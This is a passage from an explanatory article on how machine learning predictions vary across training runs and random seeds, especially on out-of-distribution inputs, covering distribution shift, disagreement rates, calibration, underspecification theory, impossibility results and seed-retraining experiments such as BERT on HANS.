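# Reproducibility and uncertainty of machine learning predictions on out-of-distribution inputs

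## What a reproducible prediction is, and what counts as an out-of-distribution input

Prediction reproducibility is the degree to which repeating a training procedure gives the same prediction for the same input. A machine learning model is a program that computes predictions using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the training procedure sets from examples. One complete training is called a run. Most training procedures involve chance. For a neural network, chance determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A random seed, a number the programmer gives to the random number generator, fixes those choices. Runs of the same procedure on the same data with different seeds produce different weights and, for some inputs, different predictions.

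Training examples constrain a model most tightly on inputs that resemble them. On inputs that do not, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, two training runs with the same test score may give different answers. This matters to anyone who acts on a single answer, such as a diagnosis or a choice of which compound to make, because they cannot see what another run would have given.

### Reproducing a result and reproducing a prediction

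The definitions in the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) are now a common reference point. A second researcher reproduces a result by running the original code on the original data under the same conditions and getting consistent results. A new study replicates a result by collecting its own data on the same question and getting consistent results. Some fields have used the two words the other way round. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on the subject and found that "reproducibility" covered eight separate concerns, from rerunning one's own code to choosing between two models.

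Retraining with a new seed falls between the Academies' two definitions, since the data and code stay the same but one condition changes. The closest established idea comes from *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022), which calls an experiment "outcome reproducible" if the repeat gives every test item the same label as the original did. A weaker standard, "analysis reproducible", requires only that the same analysis lead to the same conclusion, for instance that one model beats another.

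Prediction reproducibility concerns individual predictions rather than published scores, and a score can stay the same while the predictions behind it change. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an account of a competition entry, two runs with different seeds had the same error score, .039, on a test of 1,000 items but disagreed on 17 of them. Across twelve runs, 92.0% of the items were predicted correctly in every run, 1.8% in none, and the remaining 6.2% in only some. The paper attributes this variation to the seed alone, although the runs also used three sizes of training set.

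### What differs from one run to the next

Gundersen and colleagues list 41 decisions that can make a machine learning study hard to reproduce. Many concern how researchers analyse and write up an experiment. The ones that change the trained model concern the random seed, the order of the data, the sample of data, the hardware, the software and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the size of each training step, that a person or a search program picks before training).

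In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) separated some sources of variation between training runs. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, five times under each of several conditions. On an ordinary processor with nothing fixed, pairs of runs gave different labels to about 8.0% of the test images. Starting every run from the same weights reduced this to 5.7%, while fixing only the order of the data left it almost unchanged at 7.9%. Fixing both eliminated disagreement on the ordinary processor, but 3.7% remained on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. Accuracy stayed near 92% under all conditions.

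The remaining differences on the GPU come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a "deterministic mode" in the software makes a computation repeatable only on the same machine. A different chip can still give a different result. The same seed also produces different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

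Rounding can also affect predictions after training, when the weights are fixed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a language model with seven billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points, depending on how many requests the system processed together, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation. Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so makes the system somewhat slower. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can recompute any single training step on several kinds of chip and get identical bits. This lets an outsider check how the developers made the model. The model's predictions still depend just as much on the seed, because another seed would have produced a different but equally repeatable model.

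Software differences can be large and hard to notice. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) modified three standard example programs to run deterministically, then ran each five times in every combination of 13 hardware and four software environments. The accuracy range exceeded 6% for two of the programs. For the third, which classifies handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 99% in every run. Part of the variation came from a bug in an NVIDIA software library. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but an official software package from July 2022 still contained the faulty version.

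A case from materials science shows that validation scores can miss such a difference. Hattrick-Simpers had published a model that predicts a property of metal hydrides, to help find materials for hydrogen compressors. The original used two Java programs: Magpie, which turns a chemical formula into a list of numerical descriptors, and Weka, a machine learning library. In *Comment on “A simple constrained machine learning model for predicting high-pressure-hydrogen-compressor materials”*, Hattrick-Simpers and DeCost (2020) report that they rewrote the model for Matminer and scikit-learn, which do the same jobs in Python, and noticed that the predictions had changed. Both versions nominally used the same method, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. To compare them, Hattrick-Simpers and DeCost trained 50 models on each platform, each time on a random 90% of the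 data. Validation scores agreed within their margins of error, but on a separate holdout set the Magpie/Weka models had a mean absolute error of 5.6 ± 0.4 and the Matminer/scikit-learn models 4.2 ± 0.4. They do not establish the cause, but suspect that Magpie treats duplicate compositions differently or that the two libraries build their forests in different ways.

The random seed can matter a good deal in computational materials science. Persaud, Ward and Hattrick-Simpers (2023), in *Reproducibility in Computational Materials Science*, tried to reproduce an earlier Magpie model's predictions for five unexplored compounds that looked promising for solar cells. Nobody had recorded the original seed, so they retrained the model with ten different seeds. The predictions for each compound varied widely. Most of the published values lay towards the edge of the new range, and one lay outside it.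 The seed therefore did not fully explain the difference between the published and retrained predictions, and they suspect that the published predictions came from a different version of the software than the one released.

The training data also varies whenever someone retrains a model on new records from the same population. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) studies this source of variation on its own, in chemistry.

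### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution, in this setting, describes how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the answer. The joint probability splits in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Distribution shift means that *p(x, y)* differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. The common types differ in which factor of *p(x, y)* changes and which stays the same.

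Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. For example, an app trained to name garden plants from summer photographs may receive pictures of bare stems in January. The correct label for a rose is still "rose", even when the picture shows only its stems.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Consider a model that tells flu from a cold by the patient's symptoms. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of patients have flu, so *p(y)* changes, but each illness causes the same symptoms as before, so *p(x | y)* does not. A fever now points to flu more strongly than it did in the training data, so a model that keeps its old probabilities will understate the chance of flu.

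In concept shift, *p(y | x)* changes, so the right answer for the same input changes. For example, a model that uses a used car's age, size and engine to predict whether it will sell within a month goes out of date when fuel prices double, even if the cars on offer are the same as before. In that case, no check of the inputs alone can detect the shift, and strictly speaking none of the inputs is out of distribution.

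Covariate shift also comes in degrees, and the degree matters more for reproducibility than the type does. If 2% of the plant photographs in training showed bare stems and 60% do in January, the shift is mild because the training data include such pictures, though few. Adding more of them or giving the existing ones more weight would help. An infrared photograph is a larger shift. It has a correct answer, but the training data contain nothing like it, so the name the model returns depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Many models can fit the training data equally well and still differ on such inputs, which is called underspecification. A photograph of a mushroom is a more severe case, since no plant name is correct and the only useful response is to give none.

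No sharp boundary separates a mild shift from a new kind of input. No two photographs are identical, so whether a new one resembles the training set depends on the measure of similarity. Strictly, "out-of-distribution" describes where an input comes from rather than what it looks like, since the same blurred picture could be taken in summer or in January.

### The disagreement rate

The usual measure of prediction reproducibility for models that assign labels is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs to which two runs give different labels. For runs 1 and 2 with predicted labels ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, on *n* inputs:

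$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_1(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_2(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Engineers in industry call the same quantity churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists other names for the underlying phenomenon, including predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon effect.

Suppose two runs each predict the answers to the same ten yes-or-no cases. The first run is wrong on cases 1 and 2, and the second is wrong on cases 3 and 4, so both score 80%. On each of those four cases one run is right and the other is wrong, so the disagreement rate *D* is 40%. If both runs had been wrong only on cases 1 and 2, they would still have scored 80% each, but *D* would have been zero.

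Those two outcomes are the extremes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, here 20% plus 20%. Disagreement can be zero at any accuracy, since even two poor models may make identical mistakes.

The disagreement rate *D* does not depend on the correct answers, so anyone with two trained models can compute it on unlabelled inputs. For the same reason, it cannot detect concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change.

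### Agreement, correctness and stated uncertainty

Discussions of reliability often conflate three questions: whether different runs agree, whether their predictions are correct, and whether a model's output indicates uncertainty.

Most classifiers assign a probability to each label, and that probability can rightly be below 100% for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads however much anyone studies it. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone handed a bent coin might also put the chance of heads at 50%, but a hundred tosses would improve that estimate. A reader cannot tell from a stated probability of 50% which kind of uncertainty produced it.

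A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, and a well-calibrated model can still be uninformative about individual cases. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A model can also be well calibrated on familiar inputs and badly calibrated on others.

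An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them. In a deep ensemble, the models are neural networks that differ only in their random seeds. Averaging cancels some of the chance variation between runs. Practitioners often treat the spread among the models' predictions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but the spread doesn't measure any error that all the models share.

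For example, suppose a classifier has to tell boats from cars, and in the training photographs every boat is on water and every car is on tarmac. Five training runs may all learn to classify by the background, because that is enough to separate the two classes. Given a photograph of a boat on a trailer in a driveway, all five then predict "car" with a probability of 98%. The disagreement rate is zero and the confidence is high, although every prediction is wrong.

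Shared errors are common in real models too, even on familiar inputs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Each run was right on about 76% of the test images, and pairs of runs disagreed on about 15%. When one run mislabeled an image, another run gave a different label 45% of the time and the same wrong label 55% of the time, so two runs shared an error on roughly one test image in eight. The National Academies illustrate the general point with an archery target on which three arrows sit close together in the outer ring. The shots are precise but inaccurate, and an observer who could not see the bull's-eye could not tell that they had missed it.

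Increasing agreement can also worsen calibration. In another experiment, Bhojanapalli and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards confident outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, disagreement fell slightly, from 26.8% to 25.6%, and accuracy barely changed. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 15 to 22 percentage points.

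Correctness is the hardest of the three questions to answer once a model is in use, because it requires the true answer. Checking agreement needs only a second run, and stated uncertainty needs only the model's own output. Pouchard, Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Uncertainty-Aware Quantification Framework Is Essential for Reproducible and Replicable Machine Learning Workflows*, note that models for scientific discovery often predict quantities whose true values are unavailable. A scientist may then have several conflicting predictions and no grounds for choosing between them. The paper proposes measuring reproducibility in a way that takes uncertainty into account.

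## What theory says about predictions away from the training data

Underspecification arises because the training data do not fully determine the model. Many predictors then do equally well, even on held-out data from the training distribution, and the same training recipe can return different ones. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

### Underspecification in a linear model

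The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The training set has two examples, the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (2, 0) with target 2. The total squared error is

$$L = (w_1 - 1)^2 + (2w_1 - 2)^2 = 5(w_1 - 1)^2$$

The error does not depend on the second weight, *w*₂, because the second input is zero in both examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It moves *w*₁ to 1 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, so a run that starts from the weights (*a*, *b*) ends at (1, *b*).

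Every run predicts 3 for the input (3, 0). For the input (0, 4), a run predicts 4*b*, which depends entirely on where the run started. If *b* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds, the prediction has a standard deviation of 2. A held-out test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because its second input would also be zero, so all runs would get the same score.

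Both (3, 0) and (0, 4) lie outside the training data, but the runs agree only at (3, 0). They agree there because of the assumption that the relationship is a straight line. If the true relationship bends after 2, all the runs are wrong at (3, 0).

A programmer could make the prediction at (0, 4) reproducible by starting the weights at zero in every run. Every run would then predict 0, but this adds no evidence about the second input. If the true rule is *x*₁ + 10*x*₂, every run would be off by 40. The spread between runs is also a poor guide to the error. Drawing the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would shrink the spread from 2 to 0.2, so an ensemble would look ten times more certain with the same data.

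Larger models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe underspecification as a gap between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform the task as desired. In the earlier example of boats on water and cars on tarmac, someone has to specify that the label refers to the object, not the background.

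Teney and colleagues also propose measuring what fraction of the models an architecture can represent belong to the largest set whose members all have low training and validation error but disagree with one another on almost every OOD input. Taken literally, this measure fails for yes-or-no labels, the case they define it for, because at least two of any three such classifiers must agree on each input. Requiring disagreement on a substantial share of inputs instead would avoid this problem.

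The experiments by Teney and colleagues are more persuasive than the definition. They trained several networks together, with a penalty that pushed each to respond to different features of the input. Three networks trained this way to answer questions about pictures gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that validation accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on OOD inputs without further assumptions. Their networks differed because of the penalty, but they cite experiments by D'Amour and colleagues in which changing only the random seed produced wide differences in OOD performance.

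### Near-certainty far from the data

Underspecification does more harm because a large family of networks gives highly confident predictions far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, as an input moves away from the origin in almost every direction, the probability that such a network assigns to one of its classes approaches 100%.

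The proof uses the fact that these networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. The units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and the network computes one such function in each region.

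Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, the point α*x* eventually enters one that extends to infinity and stays there. In that region the network's score for class *k* is *v*ₖ·(α*x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed. The gap between the scores for classes *j* and *k* is

$$\alpha\,(v_j - v_k)\cdot x + (a_j - a_k)$$

which grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, the usual last step of a classifier, converts score gaps into probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Moving ten times as far out can thus turn a mild preference into near-certainty, although the network has received no further evidence.

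The theorem requires a piecewise linear network. This includes fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units, but excludes transformers, which most language models use. Within a region, no two classes may have the same *v*, since the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. "Almost every direction" excludes the rare directions in which the leading scores grow at exactly the same rate. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1.

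Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant. It cannot help here, because a gap between scores that grows without limit still does so after division. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, since these inputs have high confidence. The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose scores shrink with distance from the training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those points.

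*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that when ReLU networks that predict quantities have far more weights than they need and are trained by gradient descent, their predictions approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. These networks therefore extrapolate badly when the true relationship is curved.

Hein's theorem guarantees that one class will get nearly all the probability far from the training data, but different runs may pick different classes. Suppose the linear model's output is the score of a two-class classifier trained on examples whose second input is always zero, and *b* follows a normal distribution. For the input (0, 40), the score is 40*b*. About 82% of runs then assign more than 99% probability to one class, and these runs split evenly between the two classes. A user who sees only one of them has no reason to suspect that another seed could reverse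 the answer.

Averaging the runs' probabilities in this example gives about 50%, the appropriate figure when the data contain no information. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a similar kind of averaging limits overconfidence in general. They replace the single trained value of each weight with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around it and average the predictions over that distribution. For a two-class network in which only the last layer has such distributions, the averaged score is approximately

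$$z(x) = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

Here φ(*x*) is the output of the earlier layers, μ contains the trained weights of the last layer, and Σ describes the spread around those weights. As the input moves away from the training data, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant and the predicted probability stays below 100%.

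How far below 100% the probability levels off depends on the spread of the weights. If a single weight has a trained value of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability levels off at 72%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it levels off at 99%, which does little to correct the overconfidence. The limit therefore need not be near 50%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove their result only for two classes.

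They set the spread with the Laplace approximation, which calculates it from how sharply the training objective curves around the trained weights. This requires no retraining and, with two classes, leaves the predicted labels unchanged. They choose the one remaining free setting partly to produce low confidence on images of random noise. A larger spread also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

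In two-class tests on noise images with all pixel values multiplied by 100, ordinary networks had an average confidence between 98.8% and 100%. The last-layer method reduced this to between 50.6% and 67.5%, though the test conditions were favourable because the tuning had also used noise. With more than two classes, where the proof does not apply, the results were mixed. For noise multiplied by 2,000, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% in a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but only from 100% to 99.9% in one trained on handwritten digits. A more computationally demanding version that gave every layer a distribution reduced the digit network's average confidence to 55.6%.

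### Drift towards a constant

Magnified noise is an unusual input, and networks can behave quite differently on OOD inputs of ordinary size. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often move towards one fixed value. That value is close to the "optimal constant solution", which is the best single answer for a model that must ignore its input. For a classifier, this solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a model that predicts a quantity with an error bar, it is roughly the average of the training targets, with a wide error bar.

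They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise and photographs replaced by sketches. They measured how far each test set had shifted by training a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. The network's outputs tended to be closer to the constant when the two were easier to tell apart. The trend appeared with three training objectives and in both convolutional networks and transformers. Models trained to predict error bars predicted wider ones under shift, so smaller outputs alone would not explain the trend.

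The proposed explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving mainly the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output came close to the optimal constant solution.

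Kang and colleagues give only partial mathematical support for this explanation. They analyse a simplified ReLU network with two classes and inputs of length at most 1, and prove that the output is small if the signal misses a very narrow range of patterns. They hypothesise that OOD inputs do miss this range, and their measurements on two image datasets support this. The final bias matches the optimal constant only if the training examples nearest the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The trend also has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Kang and colleagues write that they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how strong it will be.

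These findings are compatible with Hein's theorem because the two concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. The theorem applies when the numbers in the input grow very large, as when a sensor reports in grams instead of kilograms. The drift tends to occur when the numbers stay in their usual range but the content is unfamiliar. Kristiadi measured both effects in one ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 97.1% on CIFAR-10 test images, 62.5% on photographs of house numbers and 98.7% on the magnified noise. Full reversion to the constant would have given about 10% on the house numbers, so the drift was substantial but far from complete.

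As predictions drift towards a constant, runs should become more alike, because all runs on the same data share the same label frequencies. The disagreement rate may not show this. If ten classes are equally common and two runs assign each of them about 10%, tiny differences decide which label comes first, so the runs report different labels even though their probabilities are almost identical.

The constant can also be useful if it leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each choice in a ten-class task: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Picking any fixed class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that has reverted to the constant predicts −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. Across four datasets, this system declined more often as the shift increased. An ordinary classifier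 with the same choices almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training, and it earned a lower average reward under shift.

### Why no method is reliable under every shift

Better architectures and averaging can improve a network's behaviour on some out-of-distribution inputs, but two groups of theorems show that no method works on all of them. The proofs in both groups construct two situations in which the learner receives the same data but the right answers differ, so any learner fails in at least one.

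The first group concerns domain adaptation, in which a learner has labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from the target distribution it will face. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some rule in the class that the learner considers has low error on both.
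- The correct label for any given input is the same in both, which is the covariate shift assumption.

One of their constructions places closely spaced points along a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. The even points all have label 0 in one possible world and label 1 in the other. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable, since any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of each. Covariate shift also holds in both worlds, because no point occurs in both sets and so none can have conflicting labels. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Whatever rule it returns, the rule's error rates on the target inputs in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

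Ben-David and colleagues use this construction to prove a theorem about learners without labelled target examples. For any such learner and any amount of data, there is a labelling under which its target error is at least 50% with probability at least 50%, even though the inputs are similar and covariate shift holds. A second theorem gives the same result when covariate shift holds and some rule has low error on both distributions, but the inputs are not similar. When the inputs are similar and such a rule exists, even the simplest learner succeeds. Much of the literature relies on covariate shift, but assuming it adds nothing to these two conditions and cannot replace either of them.

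These worst-case results show that a guarantee needs further assumptions, but not how often real shifts resemble the construction. In practice, neighbouring points nearly always share a label, which makes the odd-even world look contrived, but relying on this is itself an assumption about the task. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* likewise shows that, under covariate shift, guarantees require a prohibitively large training sample unless there is strong prior knowledge of the task.

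The constructions also undermine a popular correction, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. In one of Ben-David's examples, this reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero, but in another, with the same labelled training data and target inputs, it raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

The second group of theorems concerns OOD detection, the more modest aim of recognising OOD inputs and declining to answer. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that trains only on in-distribution data and must then classify in-distribution inputs and flag the rest. They count detection as learnable over a set of situations if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the training sample grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

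If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class of detectors. The obstacle is overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Suppose a blurred photograph could come from either. The best detector accepts it if unfamiliar inputs never occur, but rejects it if nearly all inputs are unfamiliar. The training data are the same in both cases, since they contain no unfamiliar inputs.

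Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that this happens when three conditions hold together: for every input, some detector in the class would flag it; some detector in the class accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar; and the class has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which makes ordinary learning from a single distribution possible but does not ensure that detection is learnable. Similar results hold if the detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

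Detection becomes possible under narrower assumptions. When familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, and the class of detectors would need to be correspondingly large. A more practical condition applies when there are finitely many possible training distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when each training distribution has a single detector that is close to the best both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues take this to support detection of images that differ clearly from the training set in both content and style. They also conclude that nobody should expect a universal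 detector.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative learnability results become positive when uniform learnability is replaced with non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the required size depend on the case. This helps less when the dataset is fixed, because there may be no way to tell whether it is large enough for the case at hand.

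### Replicable learning

None of these impossibility results prevents two runs from agreeing. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, gave a definition under which whole models come out identical. It applies to a learning algorithm *A* that receives a random sample *S* and a string of random bits *r*, which plays the part of the seed. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for two independent samples from the same distribution,

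$$\Pr\left[A(S_1; r) = A(S_2; r)\right] \ge 1 - \rho$$

The data change between the runs, but the random bits stay the same. The paper called this property reproducibility, but its authors later adopted "replicability" to match the Association for Computing Machinery's usage.

Fixing the seed of an ordinary training program does not achieve this, because a new sample usually changes the weights at least slightly. Replicable algorithms remove such differences by rounding. Suppose two samples give estimates of 0.612 and 0.618 for the same proportion. Both runs divide the number line into cells 0.1 wide, starting from the same randomly chosen offset, and report the midpoint of the cell that contains their estimate. They report different numbers only if a cell boundary falls between 0.612 and 0.618, which has a probability of 0.006/0.1, or 6%. The offset is random because the true value might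 lie on a boundary of a fixed grid, and the runs would then disagree about half the time.

Replicability requires more data. Cutting that 6% to 0.6% with the same cells requires estimates ten times closer together, which takes about a hundred times as many examples. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind need about 1/ρ² times as many examples, where ρ is the allowed probability that two runs differ. Ignoring constants, that factor is roughly 100 when ρ is 10% and 10,000 when it is 1%. Impagliazzo and colleagues also give a replicable method for learning a flat boundary between two classes. They prove that a sample size proportional to 1/ρ^(20/9) and to 1/τ^(76/9) is enough, where τ is the width of the empty margin around the boundary. Halving that margin multiplies this sample size by about 350.

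Two runs that return the identical model agree on every input, including OOD inputs, but the definition does not ensure that their OOD predictions are correct. In the linear example, gradient descent from zero is perfectly replicable for noise-free samples whose second input is always zero, yet it predicts 0 at (0, 4) whatever the true value is. The guarantee also requires both samples to come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a model retrained after the population has changed.

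Later work examines how many extra examples replicability requires. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) covers the case in which some candidate model makes no errors. It constructs hard problems to prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed, then gives an algorithm that nearly matches the bound on those problems, so they cannot be used to prove a much stronger one. The algorithm uses the shared random bits to put all the candidate models in a random order, then returns the first that fits the sample well enough. Two runs check the candidates in the same order, so they return different models only if their samples disagree about whether an early candidate fits. When several candidates fit, the order determines which one is used to make predictions on OOD inputs, so a different shared seed could lead to different predictions.

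*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the two models be identical and lets their predictions differ on a small fraction of the training distribution. One of its algorithms still needs roughly *d*·α⁻⁷·ρ⁻⁴ examples, where *d* measures the complexity of the class of candidate models and α is the permitted error. Halving α multiplies that number by 128. The relaxed requirement also no longer guarantees any agreement on OOD inputs, because it limits disagreement only on the training distribution.

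## Experiments that retrain one model with different random seeds

Theory shows that the same training procedure can produce models that disagree on inputs unlike the training data. To measure this effect in practice, researchers train a model many times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They then score each trained model on two test sets, one drawn from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. If the scores vary little on the first set but widely on the second, performance on the shifted set depends on properties of the model that the training data did not determine.

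Only the seed differs between runs, so these experiments isolate run-to-run variation but miss failures that all runs share. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks around lesions doctors had judged cancerous. Using the ink improves the score on familiar photographs, so training favors it in every run, and every run will do badly on photographs without ink. Seed experiments instead detect underspecification, where runs that score equally well on familiar data behave differently on new inputs.

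The results also apply only to the shifts tested. Runs that agree on blurred photographs may still disagree on drawings. Changing the seed also produces only some of the models that fit the data equally well, so a small spread across runs doesn't prove that the data determine the model. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative for this reason.

### A hundred runs of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It is pretrained on general text, and developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a specific task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order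 of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier added on top of BERT.

On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that a model fails if it only matches words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy across runs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Random guessing would score 50%. HANS has only two labels, so the best and worst runs gave different answers to 66.2% of these pairs.

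The spread between runs depended heavily on the type of sentence. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no run got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. All the runs had learned much the same wrong rule for passives. On sentences where word matching gives the right answer, nearly all runs scored close to 100%. Accuracy differed widely only on some constructions, including the swaps and sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", where it ranged from 4% to 76%.

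McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many sets of weights that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which set a run reaches. They expected even more variation if the pretraining were also repeated, and D'Amour and colleagues later repeated it.

### Underspecification in three simple models

D'Amour and colleagues begin with models simple enough to show where the ambiguity comes from. The first is a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of *N* people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The number of infected people, *I*, changes at the rate

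$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

where *S* is the number still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so *S* is close to *N* and the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

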